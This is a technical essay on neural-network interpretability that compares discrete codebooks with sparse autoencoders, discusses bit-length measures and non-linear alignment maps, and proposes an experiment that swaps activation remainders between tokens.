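Removing a direction is a linear operation that deletes whatever lies along the code, regardless of its size, so it treats the code as a direction. A large effect therefore cannot show that the network treats the code as simply present or absent. The probe is also a separate classifier, so its errors do not show that the model's answers changed.

Some of the largest drops in accuracy are hard to interpret. For film reviews in RoBERTa, accuracy fell from 87.8% to 5.9%, although a probe with no information about sentiment should be right about half the time. The altered vectors must still have contained information about sentiment, but in a form that usually made the probe give the opposite answer.

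This can happen if a code includes a large component that all the vectors share. Suppose that positive reviews have the vector (5, 1), negative ones have (5, −1), and the probe classifies reviews by the sign of the second number. The most important word in a positive review has the code (5, 2). Removing the code's direction from (5, 1) leaves (0.34, −0.86), which the probe classifies as negative. Removing the sentiment direction, (0, 1), leaves (5, 0), so the probe can only guess. Removing the code therefore harms the probe's accuracy more, although the sentiment direction isolates sentiment better.

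RoBERTa's codes were similar to one another, with an average pairwise cosine similarity of 0.75 for film reviews and 0.91 for news stories. As a control, the researchers removed codes that belonged to other words in the data. This reduced accuracy less than removing the right code in eight of nine cases, so the choice of code matters. But for news stories in RoBERTa, removing a wrong code still reduced accuracy from 72.8% to 28.6%, while removing a random direction reduced it only to 68.8%.

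The autoencoders probably had less of this shared component to remove, because they subtract an average vector first. The researchers also removed the vectors the autoencoders use to detect features rather than those they use to add them, because a cross-layer autoencoder adds its features at a different layer. They trained dictionaries of 24,576 to 65,536 entries on at most 16,000 texts, whereas Quirke and colleagues usually trained theirs on 10 billion tokens. Any of these differences could help explain the near-zero results in LLaMA and Qwen. Another type of autoencoder gave similar results in five of six cases and a 16.4% fall in the sixth.

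The experiment also doesn't show that 400 codes are enough to describe a layer. The decoder receives the unquantized vectors $z$ as well as the codes, so $z$ can supply whatever the codes leave out. When the researchers retrained the method without giving the decoder $z$, the falls in BERT shrank from 13–36% to 0–8%. In RoBERTa, the codes had a larger effect on two of the three tasks. This comparison measured the effects of removing codes and the similarity between them, but not how accurately the codes alone can reconstruct the higher layer.

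The evidence that the codes are readable is better. In RoBERTa, the word "entertainment" had one code in a negative review and another in a positive one. More than 90% of the words with each code came from reviews with the matching sentiment. Four language models also rated from 1 to 3 how well each method's example words or sentences explained a classification. CLVQ-VAE averaged 1.89, the single-layer codebook 1.82, the cross-layer autoencoder 1.80 and clustering 1.68. These differences are small, and the four models' rankings of the methods agreed only weakly on news stories. The rating rules also gave the lowest rating to any entry with no examples in the training data, which may have lowered the score of the autoencoder because its dictionary was much larger.

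In a human study, 14 people saw word clouds of words that shared a code or cluster and guessed how the model had classified the review. They were right 78% of the time with CLVQ-VAE and 54% with clustering. They all judged the same 19 reviews, so these rates are averages of about 15 and 10 correct reviews. The study did not include an autoencoder, so it provides no evidence that codes are easier to read than directions.

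### Comparing at equal description length

None of these results controls for how much information each description carries. One of CLVQ-VAE's 400 codes carries at most 8.6 bits, while an autoencoder can record several entries and the strength of each. Quirke and colleagues came closer to a fair test by fitting binary and continuous dictionaries to the same unmodified model with the same number of active entries, but the continuous dictionaries could still carry more bits.

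Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, propose measuring descriptions by their length in bits. They imagine sending a network's activation vectors to a friend who may reconstruct them with some permitted error. The sender transmits the dictionary once and then, for each token, the active entries and their strengths. If $k$ of $M$ entries are active and each strength takes $B$ bits, the length per token is at most about

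$$k\,(B + \log_2 M).$$

For a GPT-2 autoencoder with 65 active entries out of 25,000 and 7 bits per strength, this gives 1,405 bits. Sending GPT-2's 768 numbers directly at 7 bits each takes 5,376 bits. At the other extreme, a dictionary could have one entry for every possible text of 128 tokens, with only one entry active at a time. Ayonrinde and colleagues give 13,993 bits for this case, but they seem to have multiplied by 7 where their formula adds 7, which gives about 2,006 bits. The autoencoder's description is the shortest in either case, but it is the only one of the three that loses information.

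The formula also counts bits for the order of the active entries, which carries no information. Without those bits, the autoencoder's description is about 1,100 bits long. A codebook of the same size reaches that length with about 121 active codes, so at equal length the autoencoder's 65 graded entries should be compared with 121 codes, not 65.

In practice, Ayonrinde and colleagues recommend choosing a permitted loss, training several dictionaries that meet it, and rounding the strengths as coarsely as the loss allows. They then estimate the length from how often each entry $i$ takes each rounded value $v$,

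$$H = -\sum_i \sum_v p_i(v) \log_2 p_i(v),$$

and choose the dictionary with the smallest total. However, the sum treats the entries as independent, which puts a codebook with one active code at a disadvantage. If 400 codes are equally common, identifying the active one takes 8.6 bits, but adding up 400 separate on–off entropies gives 10.1. A fair comparison needs an efficient way of encoding each description.

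Description length can also determine whether a combination should have its own code. Suppose that fire and smoke each appear in 10% of texts. Encoding them as two vectors that add takes 0.94 bits per text, however often they appear together. With separate codes for fire alone, smoke alone and both, the total is 0.95 bits if they appear together by chance, in 1% of texts, and 0.86 bits if they appear together in 5%. The extra code shortens the description only if fire and smoke often occur together. Counting active entries would always favor the extra code, because it replaces two active entries with one.

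Ayonrinde and colleagues tested the method on images of handwritten digits, using autoencoders with the same reconstruction error. The sparsest ones learned entries that looked like whole digits, and the least sparse learned small fragments. The shortest description came from an autoencoder of intermediate sparsity, which learned pen strokes that several digits share.

But the shortest description of the activation vectors may not match what the network does with them. It might use a single code for fire and smoke because texts often mention them together, even if later layers handle them separately. Ayonrinde and colleagues suggest, as one option, defining the permitted loss by the network's next-token predictions. This helps because the description can then leave out any detail that later layers ignore.

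### Mappings that can fit any network

A limit on bits is not enough if the rest of the description can be arbitrarily complicated. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) examines a similar problem in *causal abstraction*, a method for testing whether a network implements a particular algorithm. For example, an algorithm could complete the sentence "Ann and Tom left, and Tom gave the keys to" by storing the repeated name in a variable and answering with the other name. To test for this variable, a researcher finds a matching part of the network's hidden state, replaces it with the same part from another sentence, and checks whether the network's output changes as the algorithm's would.

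The researcher can first transform the hidden state with a reversible function, called an *alignment map*, then swap some of the resulting numbers and transform the state back. Most studies use only linear maps. Sutter and colleagues proved that if the map can be any reversible function, any network can be matched perfectly to any algorithm. The proof relies only on fairly weak assumptions, such as that different inputs always produce different hidden states. Roughly, the map can then act as a lookup table that sends each state to one that gives the required output.

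They confirmed the problem in experiments. When non-linear maps were allowed, language models with random weights matched an algorithm for the names task in 100% of tests. The smallest models in the Pythia family also matched it, although they cannot do the task. As training progressed, simpler maps were enough for a perfect match. The simplicity of the map may therefore be better evidence about the network than the match itself.

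The same problem arises for codes with a powerful decoder. CLVQ-VAE's decoder has six layers and combines information from the whole text, so a good reconstruction might depend more on the decoder than on the codes. For a fair comparison, both descriptions should reconstruct the activation vector only by adding vectors from a list. This restriction assumes a form of linearity but favors neither description, since both treat the activation vector as such a sum. It does exclude representations like the onion networks', which a decoder has to read one step at a time.

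The bits needed to store the dictionary should count too. A list of 25,000 vectors with 768 numbers each takes about 307 million bits at 16 bits per number. That adds 31 bits per token over 10 million tokens, but only 0.03 over 10 billion. Leaving these bits out can therefore make a large dictionary look much more efficient than it is when the dataset is small.

### Swapping what the codes leave out

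No published study appears to have run the experiment proposed here. Researchers would choose one layer of an ordinary language model and fit a codebook and a sparse autoencoder to the same activation vectors, without changing the model. Both would have the same number of entries and the same limit on bits per token. Within that limit, each could use whatever number of active entries worked best, and the autoencoder could round its activation strengths to any precision.

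The two descriptions have to use the same number of entries, because the number of bits alone does not distinguish them. A direction for fire with a 3-bit strength carries the same information as eight separate codes for fire, but takes up one entry instead of eight.

The researchers would then replace the activation vectors with each reconstruction and measure how much the next-token loss rises. If features are only on or off, the codebook should do at least as well as the autoencoder, and the best autoencoder should use hardly any bits for strengths. If strengths matter, the autoencoder should add less loss than the codebook and use several bits for each strength. Repeating the measurement at several bit limits would show whether the result depends on the limit.

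The second half of the experiment tests the part of the vector that the codebook discards. Write each activation vector as

$$x = q(x) + r(x),$$

where $q(x)$ is the sum of its codes and $r(x)$ is the remainder. Take two tokens with vectors $x$ and $x'$ that have the same codes, and swap their remainders. Since $q(x) = q(x')$, the result is

$$q(x) + r(x') = x'.$$

The swap therefore replaces the whole vector with one from another text. For instance, the vectors for a birthday candle and a burning house might have the same codes. If these codes capture everything later layers use, the model should continue the candle text the same way after the swap. If it becomes more likely to mention firefighters, the remainder contains something the model uses.

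Small changes would not be enough to support codes, because two vectors with the same codes are usually close together and any smooth network treats close vectors similarly. The researchers would also need pairs that are equally far apart but have different codes. Suppose the boundary between two codes is at a fire strength of 0.5. Strengths of 0.30 and 0.45 then have the same code, while 0.45 and 0.60 have different ones, although the distance is the same. With $D$ as the average change in the model's predictions after a swap, the comparison gives

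$$G = 1 - \frac{D_{\text{same codes}}}{D_{\text{different codes}}}.$$

If only the codes matter, $G$ is 1. If the model responds steadily to strength and the boundary makes no difference, $G$ is 0.

| Measurement | If features are on or off | If strengths matter |
|---|---|---|
| Added loss at equal bits and list size | No higher for the codebook than for the autoencoder | Lower for the autoencoder |
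| Swaps between tokens with the same codes | Almost no change in predictions | Changes that grow with the difference in strength |
| Swaps over equal distances | $G$ close to 1 | $G$ close to 0 if the response is steady |

Exact matches are easiest to find when few codes are active. With one active code out of 10,000, a sample of 10 million tokens has 1,000 tokens per code on average. If eight codes are active, most tokens would probably have no exact match. The researchers could then use pairs that share most of their codes and move only the remainder, but this creates a vector that may never occur in the model. A single attention head would be a good place to start, because its output contains less information than the residual stream and so might need fewer codes.

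The autoencoder needs a similar check because it also leaves a remainder. Moving that remainder between tokens with similar active entries and strengths should have little effect. If the effect is large, the dictionary omits something important, and its added loss is a poor measure of how well directions can describe the layer.

Testing the procedure on a network retrained with codebooks would show whether it works. If a codebook assigns two vectors the same codes, swapping them just before they enter it cannot change the output, so $G$ must be 1 there. A small network built to use graded features should give a $G$ near 0. Running the test on a model with random weights would help separate what the network learned from what the method produces on any network.

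A low $G$ in an ordinary model could mean that the model responds to strength, or that it uses codes whose boundaries differ from those of the fitted codebook. If the model's boundary is at 0.40 and the fitted one is at 0.50, the pair at 0.30 and 0.45 crosses the real boundary, while the pair at 0.45 and 0.60 does not. $G$ would then be negative even though the model treats the feature as either on or off. Researchers could check for a misplaced boundary by moving the fitted one in small steps and recalculating $G$. A sharp peak at one position would suggest a real boundary there, while a flat curve near zero would suggest that the response changes steadily with strength.
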